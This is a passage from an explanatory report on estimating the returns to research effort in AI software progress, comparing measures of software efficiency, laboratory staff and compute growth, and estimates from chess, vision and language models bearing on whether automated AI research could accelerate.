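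In their work on forecasting time horizons, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate that software progress is about 3.5-fold a year. Tadepalli reports their figure as 1.27 log points per year, with a 95% interval of 0.67 to 3.61, or roughly 2-fold to 37-fold a year.

The highest estimate comes from Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 language-model study. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, he put all software gains together at about tenfold a year, or 2.30 log points. This is higher than the older estimate of 0.99 partly because it has a broader scope, so the two do not directly contradict each other. The newer estimate is also less certain. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the assumptions behind estimates of software progress could change some of them by close to an order of magnitude. It adds that most of the progress may have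 come from better data, and that much of the measured gain may reflect a few scale-dependent changes.

### Why capability scores do not fit the ratio

Halving the compute that a model needs doubles the supply of research effort, so an r of 1 marks the threshold. The growth rate of a capability score would be easier to use, but an r of 1 would no longer mark the threshold, because doubling a test score does not double the supply of research effort.

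Percentage scores are the most obviously flawed measure of improvement because they cannot exceed 100%. If one model doubles the score from 40% to 80%, the next cannot double it again. The price study therefore used the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which has no upper limit. This makes it easier to fit a line, but the result is still not a quantity of research labour.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for general capability, has no upper limit either, but its zero point is arbitrary. Suppose the best score rises from 140 to 154 in a year, a growth rate of 0.095 log points. If Epoch AI had added 100 points to every model's score, the ranking and the gaps would be the same, but the growth rate would be 0.057. If we take an exponential of the score first, the growth rate depends on which exponential we choose. Using e^(score/10) gives 1.4, and e^(score/20)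 gives 0.7. With research effort growing at 0.86, r would be 1.6 or 0.8 from the same data.

An analyst can instead use compute growth to convert index units into log points. Tadepalli cites a similar index that attributes 0.30 units of yearly progress to software and 0.27 to compute. These numbers can't go into the ratio directly, but if training compute grew 4.5-fold a year over that period, or 1.50 log points, then 0.27 units correspond to 1.50 log points and software's 0.30 units to about 1.67. The result is in the right kind of unit, but it has all the weaknesses of the residual method.

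Time horizons look more promising because they are measured in minutes and have a true zero. Tadepalli uses METR's estimate that they have doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is growth of 1.93 log points per year. Dividing this by 0.86, the annual growth in research effort, gives 2.2 doublings in task length for each doubling of effort. A value above 1 has no special significance here, because a model that can do two-hour tasks instead of one-hour tasks does not double the number of researchers. Some of the growth in time horizons also came from extra training compute. Tadepalli attributes only 46% of the growth to software, and calculating that share requires an estimate of software efficiency, which time horizons were supposed to replace.

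### From growth rates to returns

Tadepalli combines four of the estimates into a weighted average. He gives half the weight to the price data, because they concern inference, and a sixth each to the language-model, ImageNet and scale-independent rates. The average is 0.92 log points per year, which happens to equal the ImageNet rate. Without the scale-independent estimate, the average would be 1.08.

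His figure for the growth of research effort is 0.86 log points per year, based on staff numbers at leading laboratories since late 2022. The period matches the price data much better than it matches studies that go back to 2012. Using it for every estimate shows how much the choice of numerator matters:

| Measure of software progress | Growth per year | Log points per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
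| Scale-independent changes only | 1.09-fold | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| ImageNet, and Tadepalli's average | 2.5-fold | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Inference on GPQA Diamond | 3.2-fold | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| All software gains | 10-fold | 2.30 | 2.7 |

At this rate of effort growth, r is 1 if software efficiency doubles every 9.7 months. That doubling time is within the 2024 language-model study's interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, and within the intervals for ImageNet and inference prices.

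## Measuring how fast research effort grows

The denominator of r is the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli estimates it at 0.86 log points per year, but staff counts for individual laboratories give rates from about 0.3 to 1.1. If software efficiency triples each year, r is 3.3 at the low end of that range and 1.0 at the high end. Compute is also an input to research, and including it changes r again.

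An incomplete count of researchers still gives the right growth rate if it covers the same share of them every year. If that share changes, the growth rate will be wrong. For example, a count that covers half of all researchers at the start and three-quarters of them three years later overstates growth by 0.14 log points per year.

### Papers and authors

Publication records sort papers by subject and go back decades, covering years for which there are no good staff figures. For language models, Ho and Whitfill counted papers in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications, using its labels for natural language processing and deep learning. They treat the number of papers as a proxy for the number of researchers, weighted by how much each one publishes.

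An analyst could instead count authors, but that would give a student who helped with one paper the same weight as someone who worked on the subject all year. A paper count would overstate growth in effort if researchers started to split the same work into more papers.

Both counts leave out people who train models without publishing, and AI companies employ many of them. If companies publish a falling share of their work, the number of papers will grow more slowly than research effort, and the estimate of r will be too high.

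Deciding which research fields to count is also difficult. The Transformer uses "residual connections", shortcuts that carry a signal past a layer of the network, which draw heavily on work in computer vision. A count limited to language research leaves that work out, but Ho and Whitfill point out that including all of computer vision would add many papers unrelated to language models. A count of all AI research would be broader still. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* gives about 242,740 AI publications in computer science for 2023.

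### Staff of the leading laboratories

Staff counts include people who never publish. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold per year (0.85 log points) since November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that month, and its hiring sped up around the same time. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold per year from 2023 to 2025. That is 0.69 to 1.10 log points per year, which would put r between 1.6 and 1.0 if software efficiency triples each year.

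Analysts have to piece these figures together from several sources. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* uses company statements, press reports and estimates from market research firms, which may survey companies or collect LinkedIn profiles. In 2025 it put OpenAI's staff at about 7,400, Google DeepMind's at 6,700 and Anthropic's at 2,300. Epoch AI relies on company disclosures and media reports, which often give lower numbers. Its data suggest OpenAI would not reach 7,400 employees until 2027. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has cautioned against the higher numbers for his company.

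A constant gap between the two kinds of source would do no harm, but they also disagree about growth:

| Staff count | Growth per year | Log points per year | r if software grows at 1.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, mixed sources | 1.4-fold | 0.34 | 3.3 |
| OpenAI, disclosures and media reports | 1.7-fold | 0.53 | 2.1 |
| OpenAI, mixed sources | 2.0-fold | 0.69 | 1.6 |
| OpenAI since November 2022 | 2.3-fold | 0.85 | 1.3 |
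| Anthropic, mixed sources | 2.4-fold | 0.88 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic, disclosures and media reports | 3-fold | 1.10 | 1.0 |

The mixed sources give faster growth for OpenAI but slower growth for Anthropic, so neither kind of source gives consistently faster growth. Some of the difference may come from how the estimates are dated. Many give only a year, and *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* dates these to 1 July. It reports that choosing other dates can change the growth rate by 0.4-fold a year. For OpenAI, a change of that size would give growth of either 1.6-fold a year, with an r of 2.3, or 2.4-fold a year, with an r of 1.3.

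Combining figures from different kinds of sources is even riskier. News reports gave OpenAI 770 employees in November 2023. Comparing that figure with the 7,400 for 2025 would suggest that the staff had more than tripled each year, but part of the apparent growth would come from switching to a source that tends to give higher numbers.

The single-company rows are also a poor match for an industry-wide rate of software progress. The mixed-source figures imply that the three laboratories' combined headcount grew from about 9,400 to 16,400 in a year. That is 1.7-fold growth, or 0.55 log points, which makes r about 2.0. The combined rate is well below OpenAI's because DeepMind was already large and grew slowly.

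These rates mostly cover the years up to 2025. Epoch AI notes that its latest staff figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are older than its latest revenue figures.

### Research staff only

A laboratory's total headcount includes salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. It grows at the same rate as research staff if researchers' share of the total stays constant. If their share falls, research staff grows more slowly than total headcount. Suppose total headcount grows at 0.85 log points per year while the research share drops from 60% to 40% over three years. The falling share subtracts 0.14 log points per year, so research staff grows at 0.71 log points per year and the estimate of r rises from 1.3 to 1.5.

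The share has probably fallen. *The Evolving AI Workforce* (2025), a preprint covering 19 AI companies from 2023 to 2025, finds a significant shift towards sales, operations and other non-technical work. These companies are of many kinds, so the findings may not apply to the few laboratories that matter most here.

Companies' headcounts also include different kinds of staff. Epoch AI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI advertised sales roles, whereas DeepMind's job adverts revealed little about sales because Google already has a sales organisation. DeepMind's headcount may therefore be closer to a count of researchers than OpenAI's. But a merger can enlarge a division without adding anyone to the field. Epoch AI's *AI companies* database counts the staff of Google's main AI division, which grew when Google merged DeepMind with its Google Brain team.

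Even with a full staff list, an analyst would have to decide which engineers to include. Epoch AI found ten open roles at OpenAI for work on Codex, its coding tool, and five at Anthropic for work on the rival Claude Code. Much of this work is on scaffolding. The engineers who do it belong in R if A includes gains from scaffolding, but not if A measures only how much compute a model needs in training.

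Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish staff numbers by seniority, with researchers separate from engineers, so that analysts could treat the groups as different inputs instead of adding them together. In the meantime, job adverts are some evidence of staffing. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page lists a daily archive of adverts from OpenAI and Anthropic, though adverts show the staff a company hopes to hire rather than its current staff.

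### Spending divided by wages

One way to measure research effort is to divide research spending by a wage index, as Bloom and colleagues did for other industries. This avoids having to decide who counts as a researcher, and it gives more weight to better-paid people, who may contribute more. In Cunningham and colleagues' general version, growth in research effort equals growth in research spending minus growth in the prices of research inputs.

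For AI laboratories, both research spending over time and a suitable price index are hard to obtain. Cunningham and colleagues have found spending estimates for several laboratories, but no time series. They also say that no existing price index fits, because compute gets cheaper quickly while wages do not.

Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million each on researchers and compute, and doubles both amounts the next year. Meanwhile, wages rise by 5% and the price of compute falls by 30%. The laboratory can now pay for 1.9 times as many researchers and 2.9 times as much compute. If each input gets half the weight, effort has grown by 0.85 log points. An analyst who divided all the spending by the wage index would get 0.64. If software grew by 1.10 log points over the same year, that analyst would estimate r at 1.7 instead of 1.3.

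The choice of wage index also matters, especially when laboratories compete for a small number of people. If a laboratory doubles everyone's pay and keeps the same number of staff, dividing its wage bill by its own average wage shows no growth in effort. Dividing by a national index for scientists' pay that rose by 5% shows growth of 90%. The first result is right if the higher pay only stopped people from leaving for a rival. The second is closer if the laboratory replaced its staff with researchers who were worth the higher pay.

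### Changes in researcher quality

If later recruits are less productive, as Erdil and colleagues warn, r could be considerably higher than researcher numbers suggest. If each of a laboratory's first hundred researchers contributes twice as much as each of the next nine hundred, effort grows only 5.5-fold when the number of researchers grows tenfold. If that growth takes three years, the number of researchers grows by 0.77 log points per year, but effort grows by only 0.57. With software growing by 1.10 log points per year, r would be 1.9 instead of 1.4.

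This dilution is different from the duplicated work that λ measures. Copies of an AI system could duplicate each other's experiments, just as equally good human researchers can, but adding more copies would not lower their average ability. An r that includes the effect of weaker recruits therefore understates what a growing population of AI researchers could do.

Inexperienced recruits don't distort headcount as a measure of how fast effort grows, provided their share of the workforce stays constant. If new recruits take two years to become fully productive, a laboratory that doubles every year always has the same proportion of beginners, so average quality stays constant and headcount grows at the same rate as effort. If the laboratory starts growing faster, the proportion of beginners rises, and headcount temporarily overstates the growth of effort. This may have happened after the release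 of ChatGPT. If laboratories also had to recruit less able people each year, the overstatement would continue for as long as that went on.

Researcher quality could also have risen. High pay and plentiful compute may have drawn the best researchers out of universities, and people who joined in 2022 had several more years of experience by 2025. Without data on seniority or individual output, even the direction of the correction is uncertain.

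Better tools, now including AI, also help each researcher get more done. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, according to a statement quoted by Cunningham and colleagues. In October, Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month. A headcount for 2026 leaves out all of this AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues think the contribution from AI was probably small before coding agents became common, so the omission should matter less for estimates that end in 2024 or earlier.

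### Where to draw the boundary

Laboratories draw on university papers, open-source code and their rivals' work. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models innovation as a network in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Counting only laboratory staff overstates the growth of effort and understates r if outside researchers contributed to the gains but their numbers grew more slowly.

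The size of the error can be large. Take software growth of 1.10 log points per year again. Suppose laboratory staff grows by 140% a year, which is Anthropic's rate in the mixed sources, and suppose for illustration that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grows by 23%. The two growth rates are 0.875 and 0.207 log points:

- With laboratory staff, r is 1.10 / 0.875, or about 1.3.
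- With sector-wide staff, r is 1.10 / 0.207, or about 5.3.

Both results are above 1, but the first is much easier to overturn. It would fall below 1 if software efficiency grew by less than 0.875 log points per year, which is within the uncertainty of most estimates. The second would fall below 1 only if growth were less than 23% a year.

Neither count weights outsiders well. The first gives them no weight, and the second gives an engineer at a small company as much weight as a researcher at OpenAI. Ho and Whitfill think the true r may be higher than the estimate from a laboratory count, because staff and compute probably grow more slowly in universities. They also give a reason not to raise the estimate too far: ideas from outside the major companies may be much less useful, since it is unclear whether they will work at the scale of the largest models.

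A sensible measure would weight outsiders by how much their work contributes. If laboratories supply half of the relevant effort and the outside pool grows at 0.15 log points per year, the total grows at 0.51, the average of 0.15 and the laboratories' 0.875. This makes r about 2.1.

The weights change as laboratories grow. If laboratories start with only 20% of the relevant effort, the total at first grows at 0.30 log points per year. After three years at the same rates, they supply nearly 70% of the effort, and the total grows at 0.65 log points per year. An analyst would estimate an r of 3.7 from the first year and 1.7 from the last, even though the difficulty of finding ideas had not changed. A single growth rate for the whole period does not show this shift in weights, and the shift also violates the assumption of balanced growth.

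When a professor joins OpenAI, the count of laboratory staff rises by one but the sector-wide count doesn't change. The sector-wide count is more accurate if the professor was already doing useful work on language models. It understates the growth in effort if the professor previously worked on something unrelated or had too little compute to test ideas properly. A move from OpenAI to Anthropic raises Anthropic's growth rate but adds no researchers to the field.

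### Matching the people to the gains

The denominator should cover the same field and period as the software gains in the numerator, and it should count the people whose work produced those gains, whoever employed them.

Recent staff growth is a poor measure of research effort for the language-model and ImageNet studies, which mostly cover the years before ChatGPT. Growth in the number of publications in each field would be a better measure, with some allowance in the language-model count for work on computer vision.

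The price data fit the recent staff counts better, but the main price-based estimate uses open-weight models, many of which come from companies such as DeepSeek and Meta. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* found too little data on either company's staff to estimate a trend. Using OpenAI's staff growth instead assumes that its rivals hired at the same pace or mainly copied its discoveries.

If A includes gains from better data, staff counts miss some of the people who produced those gains. Laboratories pay outside contractors to write and check training examples, but Epoch AI tries to count full-time permanent staff and leaves out part-time data contractors. If spending on contractors grew faster than the number of permanent staff, even a perfect count of permanent staff would understate the growth of effort and so overstate r.

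Analysts may also need to offset the periods they compare, because research takes time to reach a released model. Someone hired in January may first affect a model that comes out the following year. This delay doesn't change the growth rate when staff numbers grow steadily, but after a sudden rise in hiring, analysts should compare this year's gains in software quality with last year's staff as well as this year's.

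When no single count of researchers fits, an analyst can calculate r twice, once with the research staff of the laboratories that made the gains and once with everyone in the field. If outside effort grew more slowly than laboratory effort, and both counts are accurate, the true value of r should lie between the two results.

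## First estimates, from computer chess to language models

Dividing two average growth rates is the easiest way to estimate r. An analyst with yearly or monthly measurements can instead fit the idea production function to the whole series. The two methods can give very different estimates. From the same records of a chess program, Erdil and colleagues got an r of about 2.4 by division and 0.83 by fitting the function.

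### What a series adds

A series can separate λ from β if research effort rose unevenly. Suppose a team suddenly doubles its research effort. Software efficiency has had no time to change, so the jump in its growth rate depends only on λ. If effort then stays level while efficiency doubles, the fall in the growth rate depends only on β.

The idea production function has three unknowns (δ, λ and β), so estimating them requires at least four measurements of A, even with perfect data, and more if the data are noisy. With a long series, an analyst can also test the model by checking whether including research effort improves the fit and whether a fit to the early years predicts the later ones.

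A long series doesn't help much to separate λ from β if effort and efficiency rise together. Bloom and colleagues' record of the United States economy has 67 yearly values, from 1948 to 2014, but the correlation between researcher numbers and productivity is 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the record is worth only about three independent values for this purpose. They refitted the equation to 100 random resamples of the data, and six gave a negative λ, which would mean that extra researchers slow progress. The ratio r was much more stable, at about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06 when those six were excluded.

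Computer chess has a series of measurements of its progress over time, but most kinds of software do not. Epoch AI explains that data on running time or computing cost are often hard to obtain, so the best available studies usually give one average rate of progress over several years.

### The chess data

Stockfish is one of the strongest chess engines, and its code and test records are public. When its developers add an improvement, they estimate how much the program gains in Elo, the rating scale that chess players use. Erdil and colleagues collected 255 of these estimates, the earliest from 2013.

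They converted ratings into software efficiency using the Stockfish project's figures on how much the engine's rating rises when it runs faster. In their formula, a gain of E points multiplies software efficiency, A, by e^(E/143), so a gain of 99 points is equivalent to doubling the engine's speed. A version rated 198 points above an older one therefore counts as four times as efficient.

The Stockfish estimate measures research effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the platform that tries out proposed changes to the chess engine on many computers. This count reflects both labour and computing power, because each test needs a developer's idea and the computing time to try it.

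Stockfish's efficiency fluctuated from one measurement to the next, and it jumped in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. An ordinary regression works poorly on such data because it uses the logarithm of the growth rate, which is undefined when efficiency falls. Erdil and colleagues therefore added a random term to the idea production function that allows for small fluctuations and occasional large upward jumps. A model without jumps could have given biased exponents. They then estimated λ and β by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed series most probable.

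The best fit had a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, with standard errors of 0.08 and 0.07. With these values, doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by 31%, and each doubling of efficiency slows it by 28%. Their ratio, r, is 0.825, which Epoch AI rounds to 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The threshold of 1 is 1.2 standard errors higher, so the data do not rule out an r above 1. Epoch AI treats the result as weak evidence that progress would slow down over time.

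If research effort rose in step with efficiency, progress would slow gradually, with each doubling taking 6% longer than the one before. After ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement, the next doubling would take 1.8 times as long as the first.

The chess data also pass a statistical test that the economic data fail. A fit this good would be unlikely if the number of tests had no effect on progress (p = 0.004). Erdil and colleagues then fitted the equation to the first 80% of the data, with and without research effort, and compared how well the two versions predicted the rest. The later data were about 16 times as probable under the version with effort as under the version without it. They call this only a slight advantage and warn that a different specification could reverse it.

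### What the standard error leaves out

The standard error of 0.15 doesn't include uncertainty about the conversion from Elo to speed, although r depends directly on that conversion. If a doubling of speed were worth 80 Elo points instead of 99, the same rating gains would represent more doublings, and r would be 1.02.

Cause and effect may also run in both directions. Developers might run more tests when the program is improving easily, which would make testing look more productive than it is. Or they might run more when improvements become scarce, which would hide some of the effect of testing. Economists usually deal with this problem by finding something that changes the amount of effort but has no other influence on progress, but Erdil and colleagues found nothing suitable for chess.

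Fishtest's test count also omits some of the effort behind Stockfish's progress, such as the years other researchers spent developing neural networks before the engine used one. An analyst could instead count everyone who works on game-playing programs, but that number might have grown at a very different rate. Erdil and colleagues point out that in a new field, a narrow count often grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base.

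### Why division gave a higher figure

Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year while the number of tests grew by 23%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives 2.4. If these are ordinary yearly percentages, converting them to log points gives a ratio of 2.1, so the choice of unit explains only a little of the gap.

Most of it probably arose because growth was not balanced. The two rates are 0.44 and 0.21 log points per year. Putting them into the equation for changes in growth, with the fitted exponents, gives

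λ g_R − β g_A = 0.39 × 0.21 − 0.48 × 0.44 = −0.13

so at these average rates Stockfish's growth would have been falling by about 12% a year. With tests growing at 0.21, its balanced growth rate would be only 0.17 log points. Division therefore overstates r.

Growth approaches its balanced rate slowly when both β and that rate are small. With the chess figures, a small gap between growth and its balanced rate takes more than eight years to halve, so a record of about a decade is too short for simple division. Language models have improved by about 1 log point per year. If that were their balanced rate and β were the same as in chess, the gap would halve in about a year and a half. The threefold error in chess is therefore a poor guide to the likely error for AI, although the sudden rise in hiring after ChatGPT's release could still distort the ratio for a few years.

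Fitting an equation to a series does not always lower the estimate by much. For 66 years of growth in the United States economy, Erdil and colleagues get 0.27 by division and 0.25 from the fitted equation.

### Four fields with one growth rate each

Erdil and colleagues also studied four other kinds of software, for which they had only one average rate of progress each:

- In computer vision, efficiency doubled every 9 months from 2012 to 2022.
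- In reinforcement learning, the amount of practice that a system needed to reach a given score halved every 11 months from 2015 to 2019.
- SAT solvers, which search for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, doubled in efficiency every 2 years from 1997 to 2018.
- Linear programming solvers, which companies use for problems such as finding the cheapest delivery schedule, took 6.3 years to double in efficiency between 1998 and 2018.

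For research effort, they counted the authors of papers in each field in the OpenAlex catalogue.

The researchers used Bayesian inference because one growth rate cannot determine three unknowns. They started with a very broad range of possible values for r, with a 90% interval of 0.03 to 37.5, and gave more weight to values that made the observed growth rate likely. The resulting medians were 1.44 for vision, 1.58 for reinforcement learning, 3.54 for SAT solvers and 1.08 for linear programming. Simple division gives 1.45, 1.66, 4.17 and 1.51, respectively. For the two AI fields, Bayesian inference hardly changes the central estimate, but it also gives an interval.

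The figure for SAT solvers is the highest, even though they improved much more slowly than vision systems, because the rates imply that the number of authors grew at only about 0.08 log points per year, compared with 0.64 in vision. The two-year doubling time for SAT solvers is partly an assumption. Erdil and colleagues combined the usual two-year doubling time for hardware with a study's conclusion that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

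The separate exponents remain almost unknown. For computer vision, the median estimate of λ is 1.41, with a 90% interval from 0.29 to 6.02. A λ above 1 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic, but hope that the data can still determine the ratio of the exponents reasonably well.

Errors in the measured growth rate add uncertainty. The method treats vision's 9-month doubling time as exact, but the study that produced it gave a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. With the number of authors growing at 0.64 log points per year, those limits alone would put r anywhere between 0.5 and 3.3, a wider range than the published 90% interval of 0.82 to 2.42.

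Epoch AI acknowledges that the threshold of 1 does not apply exactly to the two AI fields. The vision figure concerns training compute and the reinforcement learning figure concerns the amount of practice data, so neither measures inference efficiency.

### Language models

In 2025, Ho and Whitfill applied the same Bayesian method to language models, but measured research effort by papers instead of authors. They published their results in *Gradient Updates*, an Epoch AI newsletter whose posts don't necessarily reflect the institute's views. They estimated r at 1.89 for language models (90% interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09). Their central estimate for reinforcement learning was also above 1.

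Language models are the only AI field here for which the whole interval is above 1. But the interval is valid only if the number of papers grew at the same rate as research effort. Software efficiency for language models grew at 0.99 log points per year, so an r of 1.89 implies that effort grew at roughly 0.52. If effort had grown at 0.85, the rate of OpenAI's staff growth since November 2022, r would have been about 1.2. The staff figure covers a later period and a single company, so it can't replace the paper count, but it shows how much unpublished research could change the estimate.

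Ho and Whitfill also had to assume that software progressed at a constant rate, because they had only an average. They think the arrival of reasoning models may have sped up progress. They separately correct for compute, which brings all their estimates below 1.

### Forethought's range of 1 to 4

Forethought drew heavily on the 2024 estimates, including the one for chess, and added a rough figure for algorithms of all kinds. It cited a review by Sherry and Thompson (2021), in which the median family of algorithms improved by 28% a year on very large problems. It measured effort by the growth of the computing profession in the United States. From 1970 to 2014, programming jobs increased 12-fold, bachelor's degrees in computer science 25-fold and master's degrees 20-fold. These increases average around 7% a year, and dividing 28% by 7% gives the rough figure of 4.

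In log points, the three measures of effort give values of r between 3.4 and 4.4, so the choice among them matters little. The estimated rate of algorithmic improvement is less robust. Close to half of the algorithm families hardly improved, so the median family is near the edge of that group, and a slightly different selection of families could have given a much lower rate. Another weakness is that most programmers don't invent algorithms. Forethought warns readers to be especially cautious about this estimate.

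It then makes two upward adjustments to the estimates as a whole. Developers can improve a model after its initial training, for example through fine-tuning or scaffolding, and make it run faster. These gains multiply those from better training algorithms, and Forethought allows up to a doubling of r for them. It allows another doubling for new capabilities because efficiency measures only partly capture them. After both adjustments, its best guess for r is about 1 to 4, with high uncertainty.

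*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues with good reason that a measure of software quality should in principle include new capabilities as well as efficiency, but the size of the adjustments is harder to defend. Forethought reports that single improvements made after training often raise performance on particular tasks by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. But r depends on growth rates, so it would double only if these improvements kept adding as much each year as better training methods do, without any extra growth in research effort. The adjustments can also overlap. A developer can use more efficient training to make a model cheaper or more capable, and Forethought warns against counting the full gain twice.

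Most of the estimates Forethought started from were already above 1, and both adjustments raise them, so it concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. It does not consider this extraordinary, since Davidson had estimated an r of about 7 for computer hardware and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI.

That conclusion applies to a period when compute was also growing. For a fixed stock of chips, Forethought lowers its range to about 0.5 to 2, the middle of which is 1 on a logarithmic scale. It concludes that a software intelligence explosion is "at least decently likely" under those conditions.

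### The estimates side by side

The 90% interval for chess in the table is calculated from the standard error to make it comparable with the others. The last column gives the ratio of average growth rates, where the source reports it.

| Field and source | Years of software data | Measure of effort | r | 90% interval | r by division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Erdil and colleagues | 2013–2024 | Tests per day | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 | 2.4 |
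| Linear programming, Erdil and colleagues | 1998–2018 | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |
| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | 2012–2022 | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | – |
| Computer vision, Erdil and colleagues | 2012–2022 | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning, Erdil and colleagues | 2015–2019 | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 2012–2023 | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | – |
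| SAT solvers, Erdil and colleagues | 1997–2018 | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| All algorithms, Forethought | Several decades | Programming jobs and degrees | About 4 | None | 4 |
| AI software overall, Forethought | Various | Judgement from several fields | 1–4 | None | – |

These rows are not independent. Both vision estimates rely on the same kind of publication data, and Ho is an author of both the 2024 paper and the 2025 article. The last row partly repeats the chess, vision and reinforcement learning results. Forethought's later model, whose central value is 1.2, draws heavily on the 2024 estimates, and Tadepalli's 1.07 reuses some of the same rates of software progress. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent publications would be.

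### Whether chess is a fair guide to AI research

Chess has the lowest r in the table, but it is also the only field whose estimate comes from fitting a series. Division would give chess an r of 2.4, higher than the estimates for vision and reinforcement learning. So the low figure doesn't show that ideas run out faster in chess than in AI. Fitting a series for vision might also lower its estimate, or might barely change it if growth in that field was close to balanced.

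Epoch AI gives chess the most weight because chess has the best data. The chess estimate also has the advantage of converting Elo gains into equivalent increases in running speed, a measure closer to the inference efficiency that the feedback loop depends on than training compute or practice data are.

The work of improving a chess engine is less similar to AI research. Stockfish's developers work on a single program and can test a change by having it play games. AI researchers often have to train a model before they can tell whether an idea works, and an idea that succeeds in a small model may fail in a large one. Their improvements also let models do new kinds of work, including research, whereas a better chess engine still only plays chess. Forethought gives language models the most weight when it estimates the speed of software progress, because language models are more likely than the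 other systems to be the basis of automated AI research.

The language-model estimate is more relevant to the value of r in AI, though its inputs are poor. The chess result is a reason to distrust the precision of the language-model estimate, because dividing averages gave an r well above 1 for Stockfish too, and only the detailed record showed that the underlying growth was probably slowing.

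## Counting compute as a research input

AI laboratories were buying chips for experiments while they hired researchers, so dividing software growth by staff growth alone attributes to the researchers gains that the chips helped to produce. For example, a laboratory might keep the same 100 researchers for three years, give them ten times as much experiment compute, and double its software efficiency every year. Because staff growth is zero, a labour-only ratio would put r at infinity, even if the researchers could have achieved little without the new chips.

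Omitting compute matters because automation would increase the supply of researchers without increasing the supply of chips. An analyst therefore has to include compute when measuring past growth in research effort, and then estimate how fast effort would grow if only labour grew.

### Weighting each input by its cost

Write E for experiment compute and L for research labour, whether human or AI. If a 1% rise in compute raises research effort by s percent, and a 1% rise in labour raises it by 1 − s percent, effort grows at the weighted average of the two growth rates:

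g_R = s g_E + (1 − s) g_L

The two elasticities add up to 1 if doubling both inputs doubles effort. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this assumption doesn't make the model less general, because λ can account for any loss from duplicated work.

s can't be observed directly, but it can be inferred from a laboratory's budget if the laboratory minimises its costs. Suppose a laboratory spends $200 million on compute and $100 million on researchers. If the last dollar spent on compute added more research effort than the last dollar spent on researchers, the laboratory could get more research for the same budget by moving money from researchers to compute. A cost-minimising laboratory has already made every such move, so the last dollar spent on each input adds the same effort. Raising compute by 1% would cost $2 million and raising labour by 1% would cost $1 million, so the extra compute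 adds twice as much effort. The elasticities are therefore two thirds for compute and one third for labour, the same as their shares of spending.

Real budgets may not be so well balanced. If a laboratory cannot find good researchers fast enough, another researcher would add more per dollar than another chip, so labour's elasticity is higher than its share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the shares are still informative then, because they reflect what the laboratory believes each input is worth. The formula can also include a third term for the inference compute used to run AI systems that do research, but Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much laboratories spend on it.

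### Ho and Whitfill's correction

Ho and Whitfill applied this formula to OpenAI from November 2022. They put the growth of compute at 1.3 log points per year, or 3.7-fold, and the growth of staff at 0.85. For the compute share, they started with OpenAI's 2024 budget, which had about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. That makes compute 59% of the total. Counting only research staff, but adding their equity and a broader set of research costs, gives about 75%. Their central value is the average, 0.67. With software efficiency growing at 1.1:

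g_R = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

r = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

If the denominator counted only staff, r would be 1.3. Leaving out compute has a large effect because compute accounts for about three quarters of the growth in effort.

Compute may have grown even faster, because the figure of 1.3 is based on OpenAI's spending and compute gets cheaper. If a dollar buys 30% more computation each year, compute grew by 1.56 log points a year and r is 0.83. Cunningham and colleagues instead assume that staff and experiment compute both roughly tripled each year, so their r is about 1 regardless of the spending shares.

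The second correction applies after automation. With a fixed stock of chips, g_E is zero. If AI labour grows in step with software efficiency, g_L equals g_A, and research effort grows at only (1 − s) g_A. The equation for changes in growth becomes:

d ln g_A/dt = [λ(1 − s) − β] g_A

Progress accelerates only if the *fixed-chip value*, (1 − s) × r, is above 1. With Ho and Whitfill's numbers, it is 0.33 × 0.96, or about 0.32. If λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency would take 64% longer than the one before.

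Better data on the inputs would probably not reverse this result. A compute share of 0.59 gives a fixed-chip value of 0.40, and a share of 0.75 gives 0.23. For the value to exceed 1, either the compute share would have to be below about 0.16 or, at the central share, software would have to improve more than 30-fold a year. Even Ho's later estimate of tenfold a year gives only 0.66 at the central share.

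Ho and Whitfill also divide their paper-based estimates by three, lowering the estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and for computer vision from 1.26 to 0.42. This adjustment treats the number of papers as a measure of all research effort, including compute. If the number of papers reflects only the number of researchers, the denominator should also include compute growth, and the estimates would be lower whenever compute grew faster than papers.

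### Greenblatt's lower elasticity

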